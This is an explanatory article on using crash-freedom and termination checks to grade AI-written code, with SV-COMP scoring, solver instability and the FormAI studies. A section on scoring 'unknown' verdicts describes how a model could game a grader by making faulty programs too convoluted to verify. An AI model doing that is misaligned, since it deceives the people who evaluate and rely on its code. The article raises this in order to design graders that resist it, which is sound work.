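# Memory safety, panic-freedom and termination as partial grading targets for AI-written code

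## What crash-freedom checks establish about a program, and what they leave open

Software verification uses mathematical methods to establish that a program has some property on every possible run, whereas testing covers only the runs that somebody tries. The property may concern the program's purpose, and a precise statement of what a particular program must compute or do is called a functional specification. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025) gives the example of a sorting function, which should return a sorted permutation of its input. Other properties, such as accessing only permitted memory, not aborting, and finishing, apply to any program in a given language. A tool can check these generic properties without any statement of what the program is for.

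The distinction matters more now that AI systems write so much code, often from a brief prompt in ordinary language and faster than people can review it (Lahiri 2026, *Intent Formalization*). Scoring such code automatically, whether to accept a patch or to train a model, requires a grader, a tool or procedure whose verdict serves as the score. Most programs have no written functional specification to grade against, but the generic properties can still be used because the language defines them.

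### What a functional specification costs

Part of the work is proof. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives figures for two landmark projects. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that the code meets its specification runs to about 165,000 lines in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of correctness proof. Changes also take a lot of work to verify. After the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, re-verification took around a person-year.

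AI is making proofs easier to produce. Donaldson describes the models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof, and nobody has to trust their output because a conventional proof checker can confirm it. Deciding what the program should do is harder to automate. If a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, `[1,2,3,2,4]` could become either `[1,2,3,4]` or `[1,3,4]`. Lahiri argues that only the user can say which is right, and that a wrong specification is easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, the specification for a function that returns the elements common to two lists required every element of the result to occur in both inputs and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", yet a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

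Verification researchers met this problem long before language models. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) concluded from a large industrial project that specification had replaced verification as the bottleneck for big systems. Software testers call their version the test oracle problem, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as the challenge of telling a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input. Lecture slides from the New Jersey Institute of Technology describe a partial solution called "implicit oracles", which check for things that no program should do on any input.

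### The generic properties

Memory safety means a program reads, writes and frees only memory it is allowed to use at that moment. The definition in *AutoSOUP* (2026) requires each access to refer to memory the program has properly allocated, stay within the object's bounds, and happen during the object's lifetime. After the C declaration `int a[5];`, the assignment `a[x] = 0;` breaks the bounds condition when `x` is 42. Running `free(p); *p = 1;` breaks the lifetime condition.

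In C both errors are also undefined behaviour, an operation to which the language standard assigns no meaning and after which the program may do anything. The *Educational Undefined Behavior Technical Report*, from a study group within the C standards committee (ISO WG14), explains this mainly by the overhead of defining the behaviour. Giving an out-of-range write a defined result would require every C program to test its indexes at run time and track each array's length.

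Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, accepts the overhead of run-time checks. The line `let v = vec![1, 2, 3]; v[99];`, an example from the Rust Book's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!*, makes the program panic. A run-time check fails, and the program stops in a controlled way, with an error message, before it reads memory outside the vector. Programmers can bypass such checks in blocks marked `unsafe`, where undefined behaviour is possible in Rust too.

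Arithmetic overflow occurs when a result does not fit its type, as in `x + 1` when `x` already holds the largest value. In C, signed overflow is undefined behaviour, while unsigned integers wrap around to small values. Rust programs panic on overflow in debug builds and by default wrap around in release builds. Wrapping is legal but can still produce a wrong result. With an unsigned 32-bit `x` of 2,000,000,000, the C expression `(x * 4) / 4` gives 926,258,176, and a check for undefined behaviour does not flag it.

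Termination means that the program finishes on every permitted input. The C loop `while (n != 1) n = n / 2;` finishes for every positive `n` and runs forever when `n` is 0. To prove termination, one usually names a whole-number quantity that never goes below zero and shrinks on every pass through the loop. No such quantity exists here unless something rules out `n = 0`.

### Four versions of one function

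Each of these Rust functions is an attempt to return the largest element of a list of integers.

```rust
fn largest_overread(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut best = i32::MIN;
    for i in 0..=v.len() {                      // one step too many
        let x = unsafe { *v.as_ptr().add(i) };  // no bounds check
        if x > best { best = x; }
    }
    best
}

fn largest_zero(_v: &[i32]) -> i32 { 0 }

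fn largest_panic(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut best = v[0];                        // no v[0] in an empty list
    for &x in v { if x > best { best = x; } }
    best
}

fn largest_loop(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let (mut best, mut i) = (i32::MIN, 0);
    while i < v.len() {
        if v[i] > best { best = v[i]; i += 1; }
        else if v[i] < best { i += 1; }         // equal: i never moves
    }
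    best
}
```

The over-reading version processes the list correctly, then reads one memory cell past its end. The constant version ignores the list. The panicking version is correct on every non-empty list. The looping version gets stuck when an element equals the largest so far, as in `[3, 3]`. At that point the number of elements still to visit, which is the natural termination measure, stops decreasing. The last column of the table adds a single functional test.

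| Version | Memory safety | No panic | No overflow | Termination | Test: `[3, 1, 2]` gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `largest_overread` | fail | pass | pass | pass | usually pass |
| `largest_zero` | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| `largest_panic` | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| `largest_loop` | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

(The three generic passes of `largest_overread` hold only on the assumption that the stray read does no further harm. After undefined behaviour nothing about the run is certain.)

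Only the constant version passes every generic check, and it is the least useful of the four because it is correct only when the largest element is 0. A single trivial test is enough to show that it is wrong, and the three versions that fail the generic checks will usually pass that test.

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) defines most of these properties as the absence of a fault. Its *Call for Participation*, for example, counts pointer use as valid if "there exists no finite execution of the program" that contains an invalid dereference. A program that returns immediately satisfies every generic property in the competition's 2026 list for C, which Beyer and Strejček (2026) set out in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*. It uses no pointers, does no arithmetic that could overflow, and allocates no memory that it could leak or free twice. With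 a single thread, it cannot have a data race (two threads accessing the same memory without coordination, at least one of them writing). It also terminates. The termination requirement excludes a program that idles forever, which would otherwise pass too, but not one that returns immediately. Passing is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a program is useful.

People who write a library in good faith are unlikely to submit empty functions, and there is good evidence that for real code a pass rules out a large class of defects. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rust checker of that name and its use on Hifitime, a timekeeping library that flew on a Moon landing mission. The library's author, who had no substantial experience of verification, wrote 11 small drivers that checked only for panics and similar failures. The drivers exposed eight categories of bug that 78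 existing tests had missed.

When researchers later added functional specifications to the same library, they found six more bugs. Two were ordinary overflow bugs, which generic checks could have caught if someone had applied them to the right inputs. In another, the function `total_nanoseconds()` subtracted where it should have added for negative durations longer than a century. Generic checks could not have caught this error because the function returned a wrong number without crashing. An existing test also asserted that the wrong number was correct.

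A generic check can also reject code that is fine. An empty list has no largest element, so stopping with an error is a defensible choice, and `largest_panic` may do exactly what its user wants. Some projects require panics. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of open-source verification practice, found that a third of the 12 Rust projects it studied check that certain operations do panic under stated conditions. Whether a panic is a defect depends partly on the program's purpose, which is part of the functional specification that the grader was meant to do without.

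### Why functional tests need the generic checks

If one small test exposes `largest_zero`, it may seem that a grader could rely on tests and forget the rest. Undefined behaviour is the main reason it cannot. Chen, in *Undefined behavior can result in time travel*, works through a close relative of the over-reading version, a function that searches a four-element table for a value. It amounts to this:

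```c
int entries[4];
bool contains(int wanted) {
    int k = 0;
    while (k <= 4) {                            // should be k < 4
        if (entries[k] == wanted) return true;
        k++;
    }
    return false;
}
```

A simple compiler translates this literally, so the function reads one cell too many but almost always gives the right answer. The language lets an optimising compiler assume that undefined behaviour never happens. The read at `k = 4` is undefined, so the compiler may disregard every run that gets that far. The remaining runs all find the value earlier and return true, so the compiler may replace the whole body with `return true`.

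A test that looks up a value from the table passes in both builds. A test that looks up an absent value will probably pass in the plain build and fail in the optimised one. `largest_overread` is worse because it reads out of bounds on every call, so its result is never defined and a compiler could legally turn it into `largest_zero`.

According to the WG14 report, bugs caused by undefined behaviour often do not appear at the low optimisation levels where developers usually build and debug, so many tests can miss them. A passed test on such code is evidence about one build by one compiler. But the study group holds that the standard's guarantees lapse only if a program actually reaches undefined behaviour, so a passed test on an input that never triggers it is still good evidence. A memory-safety check is the way to find out which inputs those are. The functional test establishes that the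 program does something right on some inputs, and the memory-safety check makes it reasonable to expect the same result from another compiler.

### Tools and verdicts

Four families of tools check generic properties.

- Running with instrumentation means executing the program with added checks that report an error when it happens. Sanitizers do this for C, and Miri does it for Rust. Such tools detect errors only on the inputs that somebody runs, and they cannot prove that there are none.
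- Bounded model checking translates all executions up to a fixed length into a logical formula and asks a solver for one that breaks a property. CBMC and ESBMC work this way on C, and Kani on Rust.
- Abstract interpretation computes an over-approximation of everything the program could do, such as a range for each variable. It can cover all executions, at the price of some false alarms, which are reported errors that no real run can produce. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C, includes an analyser of this kind.
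- Deductive verification proves properties from annotations that a person or an AI system writes into the code, such as what holds before and after each function. Prusti and Verus do this for Rust. The published case studies for Verus needed about five lines of proof per line of program, by the count of Delmas and colleagues.

A run ends in one of three verdicts, whatever method the tool uses. "Safe" means the tool found that the property holds within the bounds and assumptions the user set. "Violation" means the tool found an execution, or a possible one, that breaks the property. The third verdict is "inconclusive". *Software Security Analysis* (2026), course material from the University of New South Wales, lists it as UNKNOWN and applies it to tool crashes, time-outs and exhausted memory, as well as to problems the tool cannot decide.

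Better engineering cannot eliminate inconclusive verdicts. Donaldson notes that most interesting questions about programs with unbounded data are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program. Even small programs can be too hard for a tool. A bounded check that Delmas and colleagues ran on a function of a few lines, which computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers, had not finished after an hour. Such cases are uncommon in established projects. When Kolyakov and colleagues re-ran 2,005 checks from 24 projects, only 57 failed to complete, but most of the 2,005 belonged to routines that maintainers run regularly and have had reason to keep fast. Newly generated code has had no such attention, so more of its checks will probably be inconclusive. The grader's designer has to decide how to score these results. Counting them as failures penalises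 correct programs that are hard to analyse, but counting them as passes gives a model that writes code a reason to make its programs hard to analyse.

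## The Software Verification Competition: property categories and the scoring of unknown answers

SV-COMP, the competition whose property list appeared above, compares automatic verifiers on a public collection of programs. Someone grading code without a functional specification can borrow its definitions of the generic properties, its verdict format, and its long experience with inconclusive results. According to Beyer and Strejček, the 2026 edition ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 C tasks and 11 verifiers on 1,731 Java tasks. Only some of the competition's rules carry over to grading, because the competition scores tools on programs whose status is known, while a grader uses tools to score programs whose status is unknown.

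### What a task contains

A task consists of a program, a property and an expected verdict. Here is a small program in the competition's style, where `__VERIFIER_nondet_int()` stands for an arbitrary integer input:

```c
extern int __VERIFIER_nondet_int(void);

int main(void) {
    int a[4];
    int n = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();
    if (n < 0 || n > 4) return 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) a[i] = 0;    // should be i < n
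    return 0;
}
```

The expected verdict for the property "valid dereference" is FALSE, because with `n = 4` the loop writes to `a[4]`, one cell past the end. With `<` instead of `<=`, the verdict would be TRUE. The organisers often pair one program with several properties, and each pair is a separate task.

The competition writes the `valid-deref` property as `CHECK( init(main()), LTL(G valid-deref) )`. LTL stands for linear-time temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole executions. `G` means "at every point of an execution", `F` means "at some point", and `!` means "not". The definitions below come from the SV-COMP rules, except for the Java property, which appears in SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks*.

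| Property | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid dereference | `G valid-deref` | No finite execution contains an invalid pointer dereference |
| Valid free | `G valid-free` | No finite execution contains an invalid deallocation |
| No leaked memory | `G valid-memtrack` | No finite execution loses track of memory it allocated |
| Memory cleanup | `G valid-memcleanup` | No execution ends with allocated memory still in place |
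| No overflow | `G ! overflow` | No signed integer operation produces a value outside the range of its type |
| Termination | `F end` | Every execution reaches the end of the program |
| No data race | `G ! data-race` | If concurrent accesses to one location include a write, all of them are atomic |
| No run-time exception (Java) | `G ! uncaught(java.lang.RuntimeException)` | No execution lets such an exception escape |

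"Memory safety" in the competition means the first three together.

For a grader who adopts these definitions, an `abort` counts as reaching the end, so a program that aborts on every input still satisfies the termination property. The rules also assume that `malloc`, C's function for requesting memory, always succeeds, so code that doesn't handle a failed request passes. The Java property is the most similar to panic-freedom in Rust, since an out-of-range array index in Java raises the kind of exception the property covers.

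Reachability tasks differ because someone has to decide what counts as an error, usually by writing an assertion about what the code should compute. Their formula, `G ! call(reach_error())`, requires that the program never call a particular error function. For a function that returns the largest element of a list, the assertion might require the result to be no smaller than any element, which is a partial functional specification. SV-COMP (2026) lists 18,709 C tasks in this group. The other 17,693, a little under half, use only generic properties and could serve as a template for grading code that comes without assertions.

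### Points, penalties and the 94% threshold

| Answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE ("safe") | +2 | −32 (wrong proof) |
| FALSE ("violation") | +1 | −16 (false alarm) |
| UNKNOWN | 0 | 0 |

Proofs earn more because the organisers expect them to be harder to find than errors. The penalties are large so that one right answer cannot make up for a wrong one and random guessing produces a negative score.

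These numbers imply a minimum level of confidence. Let *p* be the probability, given everything a tool has worked out, that the program satisfies the property. Answering "safe" then earns on average

2*p* − 32(1 − *p*) = 34*p* − 32 points,

which is positive only if *p* exceeds 32/34, about 94.1%. If *q* is the probability of a violation, answering "violation" earns on average

*q* − 16(1 − *q*) = 17*q* − 16 points,

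which is positive only if *q* exceeds 16/17. The thresholds are the same because each penalty is 16 times the corresponding reward. A tool that is 90% sure of a proof would lose 1.4 points on average by saying so, and does better to answer "unknown". In general a penalty of *r* times the reward puts the threshold at *r*/(*r* + 1). A company that considers one wrongly accepted program as bad as 99 correctly accepted ones are good should therefore demand 99%.

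A tool that answered "safe" for every task would score far below zero under this scheme. Of the 4,145 memory-safety tasks in 2026, 1,989 were safe and 2,156 were not, so the tool would gain 3,978 points and lose 68,992.

### Witnesses

For most kinds of answer, a correct verdict earns points only if the verifier supplies a witness, which is machine-checkable evidence for the verdict, and a separate tool called a validator confirms it. The witness for a violation describes a path to the error. The witness for a proof usually contains loop invariants, facts that hold on every pass through a loop, from which the validator can reconstruct the argument. The need for validation slightly raises the confidence threshold for answering. If a validator confirms a correct answer with probability *c*, the tool should answer only when its confidence exceeds 16/(16 + *c*), or 95.2% when *c* is 0.8.

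Validators get 90 seconds of processor time to check a violation and five minutes to check a proof. Until 2025 they had 15 minutes for a proof, the same as the verifier. Beyer and Strejček say the cut is meant to encourage evidence that is substantially easier to check than the original problem.

The competition does not require a witness for every answer, though. Reported violations need one for every generic property. Proofs need one for overflow in single-threaded programs, and from 2027 SV-COMP will also require validation of termination proofs. The competition supports no proof-witness format for memory safety, data races or Java exceptions, so it counts "safe" as correct on those tasks if it matches the expected verdict. A grader of new code has no expected verdict. For memory safety, which is probably the property people most want checked, it must therefore accept the tool's answer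 unchecked or run a second tool built on different methods.

### Normalisation and resource limits

Categories differ greatly in size, and a plain sum of points would let the largest decide the ranking. SV-COMP therefore divides a tool's score *s* in each of *k* categories by the number of tasks *n* in that category, adds the results, and multiplies by the average category size:

(*s*₁/*n*₁ + … + *s*ₖ/*n*ₖ) × (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ)/*k*

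Normalisation decided the winner of the memory-safety category in 2026. CPAchecker's raw points across the six subcategories add up to 5,563 and Symbiotic's to 5,562. After normalisation Symbiotic won by 4,738 to 4,646, mainly because it did much better on a small set of array programs. A grader that pools programs from several sources must also choose how to weight them, and that choice can change the ranking of two models with close scores.

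Each verifier run may use up to 15 minutes of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processing units. A full round of the 2026 competition took 1,069,940 runs and nine years of processor time, or about 4.4 minutes per run. At that rate, checking 10,000 generated programs for a single property would take about a month on one processor core.

### What the best tools left undecided in 2026

The table gives the top two tools for each property. "Unconfirmed" answers were right but lacked a confirmed witness. "Undecided" covers everything else, including any answers the organisers discarded because the witness file was malformed.

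| Property (tasks) | Tool | Credited | Unconfirmed | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (4,145) | Symbiotic | 3,834 | 11 | 2 | 298 (7%) |
| | CPAchecker | 3,814 | 5 | 1 | 325 (8%) |
| Overflow (8,218) | UParalizer | 6,700 | 22 | 0 | 1,496 (18%) |
| | UAutomizer | 6,669 | 59 | 1 | 1,489 (18%) |
| Termination (2,146) | PROTON | 1,780 | 162 | 1 | 203 (9%) |
| | UAutomizer | 1,558 | 5 | 0 | 583 (27%) |

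The memory-safety figures overstate the tools' ability because 3,271 of the 4,145 tasks come from Juliet, a suite of small synthetic programs each built around a known type of weakness. CPAchecker got full marks on Juliet, so all 325 of its undecided tasks are among the other 874, or 37% of them. Juliet also supplies three quarters of the overflow tasks.

A separate category holds code from real systems, and results there vary widely. On 163 memory-safety tasks from coreutils, the standard Unix command-line utilities, the best score was Mopsa's 26 out of a possible 231. Mopsa gave no wrong answers in the real-systems category, so it earned points on at most 26 of the 163 tasks. The best overflow score on BusyBox, a compact set of similar utilities, was 14 out of 100. Scores were much higher on programs using uthash, a small C library for hash tables, where Mopsa scored 50 out of 54 for overflow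 and PROTON scored 54 out of 64 for termination. A short AI-written function may be closer to uthash than to coreutils, but a whole AI-written utility probably is not.

Wrong answers were rare. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C, gave 10, against 16,550 credited answers. That rate probably does not carry over to new AI-written code, because teams cannot tune their verifiers on it in advance. The competition tasks are public, and during a training phase the teams run their tools on them, inspect the results and fix bugs before the final evaluation. SV-COMP includes this phase deliberately, because the C language is underspecified and everyone has to agree on what each program means.

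### Scoring "unknown" when there is no answer key

Suppose a tool checks *n* generated programs, finds *s* safe and *v* in violation, and leaves *u* undecided. If its definite answers are right, the true pass rate lies between *s*/*n*, if every undecided program is faulty, and (*s* + *u*)/*n*, if none are. Counting unknowns as failures gives the lower bound, and counting them as passes gives the upper bound. Dropping them gives *s*/(*s* + *v*), which always falls within this range but equals the true rate only if undecided programs are faulty as often as decided ones.

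The competition's termination tasks can be used to test that assumption because their correct answers are known. Of the 2,146 programs, 1,346 (62.7%) terminate. Each tool's published points and count of credited tasks determine how many proofs and violations it found. The table shows the results for the three medallists as if they were grading unknown code.

| Tool | Safe | Violation | Undecided | Unknown = fail | Unknown dropped | Unknown = pass |
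|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,268 | 675 | 203 | 59.1% | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| UAutomizer | 963 | 600 | 583 | 44.9% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| AProVE | 970 | 83 | 1,093 | 45.2% | 92.1% | 96.1% |

All three intervals contain the true rate. Dropping the unknowns works tolerably for PROTON and UAutomizer, but for AProVE it gives 92.1% when the true rate is 62.7%, even though AProVE gave no wrong answers. AProVE is good at proving that programs finish but seldom shows that one runs forever. Two thirds of the programs it left undecided run forever, compared with 37% of all the programs, so dropping them removes mostly failures.

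Time-outs can bias a comparison between models in the same way. Suppose two models each write 1,000 programs. Model A writes plain code, and the tool finds 850 programs safe and 100 in violation, and leaves 50 undecided. Model B writes more intricate code, with 600 safe, 50 in violation and 350 undecided. Dropping the undecided programs gives safety rates of 89.5% for A and 92.3% for B, while counting them as failures gives 85% and 60%. Because each undecided program could be safe or unsafe, the true rate is 85–90% for A and 60–95% for B. These ranges overlap, so the checks do not settle which model writes safer code.

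The choice matters more once a model can adapt to it. If unknowns count as passes or are dropped, a model with 20 faulty programs in 100 can reach 100% by making those 20 too tangled to check. The competition gives unknowns zero, which can also reward unverifiable code. If a safe program earns +1, a violation −1 and an unknown 0, a model raises its expected score by making a program uncheckable whenever that program is more likely to be faulty than sound. Counting unknowns as failures is the only rule that removes this incentive altogether, and it is the right rule for deciding whether to accept a program, even though it rejects some correct ones. A report comparing models should give the three counts or the interval, and name the tool and its time limit.

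### The same program, a different verdict

An "unknown" answer is often partly a matter of luck. Many verifiers, not only bounded model checkers, rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, arrays and similar objects has a solution. Solvers search with heuristics, so a change that doesn't affect a formula's meaning can send the search down a different path and have a large effect on the solver's response. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) call this proof instability in *Mariposa*. They tested 17,043 formulas for it with a tool that renames symbols, reorders the assertions in a formula and changes the solver's random seed.

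*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) shows one way it happens. Three statements contradict each other: f(*x* + 1) > f(*x*) for every *x*, f(0) > 0, and f(3) < 0. A solver can show this by substituting 0, 1 and 2 for *x* in turn. Since such substitutions could continue forever, the solver stops at a set depth, say 3. The original rule reaches the term f(2) at depth 2. Suppose a second general rule also produces f(2), in one step that the solver counts as depth 3. If the solver records depth 2 for f(2), it has one step left and finds the contradiction. If it happens to use the second rule first, the final step exceeds the limit and it answers "unknown".

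Barring a bug in the solver, such flips are between a definite answer and no answer, so they do not turn "safe" into a genuine violation. But deductive verifiers such as Verus commonly report a failed proof attempt as an error, and a grader that treats every error as a violation would fail a correct program because of a variable's name.

Solver instability affects bounded model checkers mainly through time-outs. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) took formulas that ESBMC had generated from real programs, shuffled the order of their assertions, and ran each variant with a 20-minute limit. They called a formula unstable if the standard deviation of its variants' running times was at least as large as the mean or, where some variants timed out, if the share that finished was clearly between 5% and 95%. They tested two solvers, Z3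 and cvc5, on 100 randomly chosen formulas and 100 hard ones, on which at least one of the solvers had timed out. With Z3, 8% of the random formulas and 29% of the hard ones were unstable. With cvc5, the figures were 6% and 9%. These figures probably underestimate the instability that developers meet, since the experiment changed only the order of assertions.

A ranking can be unreliable even when only 8% of formulas time out intermittently. Suppose a benchmark has 200 programs with one formula each, and 16 of the formulas finish in time in only half of runs. The difference between two runs over the same programs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 programs, or 1.4 percentage points. A one-point lead on a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

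Researchers have tried to reduce solver instability in several ways. One approach, described in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024), puts the formula into a standard form before passing it to the solver. Another removes facts the proof does not need. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of formulas to these unneeded facts. Changing the solver itself may help most. Cebeci and colleagues changed how Z3 counts depth, which reduced flips between "proved" and "unknown" by 94% on the formulas labelled unstable in the Mariposa benchmark. Z3 has included this change since version 5.0, but it does not address variation in running time. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a small solver built for program verification, concludes that none of the earlier techniques it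 reviews fully solves the problem.

A grader can replace the time limit with a fixed resource count without modifying the solver. Z3 can stop after a set number of internal steps instead of a number of seconds, so the same formula with the same version and seed gets the same answer on a busy machine as on an idle one. This makes the grade reproducible, but renaming a variable in the formula can still change the grade.

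The other is to repeat undecided runs with different seeds and accept any definite answer, since a proof found on the fourth attempt is as good as one found on the first. If a formula succeeds on 60% of independent attempts, five attempts will produce an answer about 99% of the time. Repetition can also save time. In some of the cases Evans and colleagues measured, a formula that took nearly 16 minutes in its original order finished almost at once in another. If one seed yields "safe" and another "violation", the tool has a bug or the program was translated inconsistently, and a person should investigate before anyone uses the grade.

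## FormAI: 331,000 AI-written C programs checked up to a loop bound

In 2023 and 2024, researchers ran ESBMC, one of the bounded model checkers introduced above, on several hundred thousand C programs that language models had written. The programs had no functional specification, so the researchers checked only generic properties. They reported vulnerabilities in 51.24% of the programs in their first collection, FormAI, and 62.07% of those in its successor, FormAI-v2. Both figures depend on how far the tool followed each loop and on what it counts as a violation.

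### From a program to a formula

A bounded model checker does not run the program. It builds a formula whose solutions are the executions that go wrong. Here is the small program from the previous section again, now with ten array elements:

```c
int a[10];
int n = __VERIFIER_nondet_int();    // any integer
if (n < 0 || n > 10) return 0;
int i = 0;
while (i <= n) {                    // should be i < n
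    a[i] = 0;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The first ten passes through the loop write to `a[0]` up to `a[9]`. If `n` is 10, an eleventh pass writes to `a[10]`, which is outside the array.

Solvers work on formulas, which have no loops, so the tool first unrolls the loop. It replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, each guarded by the loop condition. With an unwinding bound of 2, the result is:

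```c
if (i <= n) {
    a[i] = 0;  i = i + 1;
    if (i <= n) {
        a[i] = 0;  i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

The tool then rewrites the program in single-assignment form, where each variable receives a value only once. The assignment `i = i + 1` has no solution as an equation, so the tool gives each new value of `i` its own name. The assignments then become equations that can all be true together, such as i₀ = 0, i₁ = i₀ + 1 and i₂ = i₁ + 1.

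Next come the generic checks. The write on pass *j* + 1 is valid if 0 ≤ iⱼ < 10, and the program reaches it only if iⱼ ≤ *n*. The tool adds similar conditions for the other properties, such as overflow in each addition. Finally it asks an SMT solver for values that satisfy all the equations and break at least one check. For the array writes and a bound of *k* passes, the question is whether some *n* from 0 to 10 and some *j* below *k* satisfy

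iⱼ ≤ *n* and iⱼ ≥ 10.

Since iⱼ equals *j*, the only solution is *j* = 10 and *n* = 10. It exists only if *k* is at least 11, so the solver finds no error with any smaller bound.

Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, give the general form. An execution is a sequence of states s₁, …, sₖ, each recording the current position in the program and the value of every variable:

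BMC(*k*) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

I(s₁) means that the program can start in state s₁, and T(s₁, s₂) means that it can move from s₁ to s₂ in one step. φ(s) means that state s satisfies the property. The first part of the formula describes the executions within the bound, and the bracket at the end requires at least one state to violate the property. *k* is the number of single steps, while the unwinding bound that users set is the number of passes through a loop.

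### What each verdict certifies

A solution to the formula is a counterexample, meaning an input and the path that leads to the violation. Raising the bound cannot invalidate it, but it applies to the tool's model of the program, which includes stand-ins for library functions.

The meaning of a pass depends on what the tool does when it stops unrolling a loop. With unwinding assertions on, it checks after the last copy of the loop body that the loop condition is false. If some execution would continue, the check fails and the user learns that the bound is too small. If the check succeeds, no execution exceeds the bound, so a pass covers every execution of the modelled program. With unwinding assertions off, the tool normally discards any execution that needs more iterations, including whatever it would do after the loop. A pass then covers only executions that stay within the bound, and the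 tool can miss a bug in straight-line code after a long loop.

| Loop condition | Bound | Unwinding assertions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i <= n` (wrong) | 10 | off | pass |
| `i <= n` (wrong) | 10 | on | unwinding assertion fails |
| `i <= n` (wrong) | 11 | on or off | counterexample, `n = 10` |
| `i < n` (right) | 10 | off | pass, up to the bound |
| `i < n` (right) | 10 | on | pass, for all executions |

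With the assertions off and a bound of 10, the wrong program and the correct one get the same verdict. Engineers who verify selected functions usually limit input sizes so that a small bound covers every loop, but nobody can do that by hand for 100,000 programs.

### Getting past the bound

One remedy is to raise the bound step by step until the tool finds a counterexample or the unwinding assertions hold. The solver can keep what it has learned from one step to the next, and Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, report that this makes some programs that need deep unrolling more than three times faster to check. It does not help with a loop that never ends, such as this one, which stores sensor readings:

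```c
int a[10], i = 0;
while (1) {
    a[i] = read_sensor();
    i = i + 2;
    if (i == 10) i = 0;
}
```

The index cycles through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so every write is valid, but no finite bound covers the whole execution. K-induction can still prove that every write is valid. The base case checks that the first *k* writes are valid. The inductive step assumes that *k* consecutive writes are valid, starting from any state, and checks whether the next one must be valid too.

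With *k* = 1 the inductive step fails, because an index of 9 is valid and the next would be 11, which is not. The program never reaches 9, but the inductive step covers every valid index, including those the program cannot reach. With *k* = 6 it succeeds, because six consecutive indexes ending in 9 would be −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and −1 is not valid. The base case confirms the first six writes, and together the two parts prove that all writes are valid.

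A loop invariant can achieve the same result with less unrolling. With the invariant that `i` is always even, *k* = 1 is enough, because a valid even index is at most 8, so adding 2 gives at most 10, which the program resets to 0. According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC can obtain invariants from a language model or from an analysis of each variable's range, though the range analysis would not discover that `i` is even. ESBMC checks the language model's suggestions with a solver before using them, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but does not lead to a wrong proof.

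### The two experiments

For FormAI, Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a "unique C [Type] example program in a [Style] style". They drew the type from a list of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader or a Wi-Fi signal analyser, and the style from a list of 100, such as "excited" or "mathematical". They also asked for programs of at least 50 lines that compile. Generating the 112,000 programs took a day and cost about $200.

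In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of prompt with nine models and searched much more deeply. They also removed near-duplicates before computing the results.

| | FormAI (2023) | FormAI-v2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 112,000 | 331,000 (310,531 without near-duplicates) |
| Models | GPT-3.5-turbo | nine |
| Unwinding bound | 1 | unlimited, with k-induction |
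| Time limit per program | 30 seconds | 500 seconds |
| Violation | 51.24% | 62.07% |
| Pass | 43.5%, together with time-outs | 8.27% |
| Time-out | counted with passes | 26.99% |
| Error or not checked | 5.2% | 2.67% |

A bound of 1 is very low and would miss the array error above by ten iterations. The 2024 team measured the effect of the bound in a trial on 1,000 programs. With a bound of 1 and a generous time limit, ESBMC passed 538 programs and found violations in 428. With the final settings, which searched deeper, it passed 416 and found violations in 519. So at least 122 of the 538 programs that passed with a bound of 1, or 23%, did not pass with the final settings.

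Raising the bound to 3 without raising the time limit increased time-outs from 21 to 94 and reduced the number of programs with a reported violation to 390. A larger bound gives the solver a larger formula, and a tool that runs out of time on it may miss a bug that the smaller formula would have exposed.

GPT-3.5-turbo's rate rose from 51% in the 2023 collection to 65% in the 2024 one, so the overall rise from 51% to 62% does not mean that newer models wrote worse code. The deeper search probably explains part of the increase, but the team also changed the counting rule. In 2023 it counted a violation only if ESBMC finished checking the whole program in time, while in 2024 it counted every counterexample, even if the run later timed out. The 2024 collection also excluded programs shorter than 50 lines.

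Allowing for undecided programs as in the previous section, between 8% and 38% of FormAI-v2 programs are free of the violations that ESBMC checks for. The authors are therefore right to report the share with violations as "at least 62.07%", provided the reported violations are real.

### What ESBMC reported

The 2024 paper opens with a program that GPT-4 wrote to add two numbers typed by the user. ESBMC reports three violations in it. One is an overflow in the addition, which happens if the user enters 2147483647 and 1. The other two are buffer overflows, one at each call to `scanf`, C's standard function for reading typed input.

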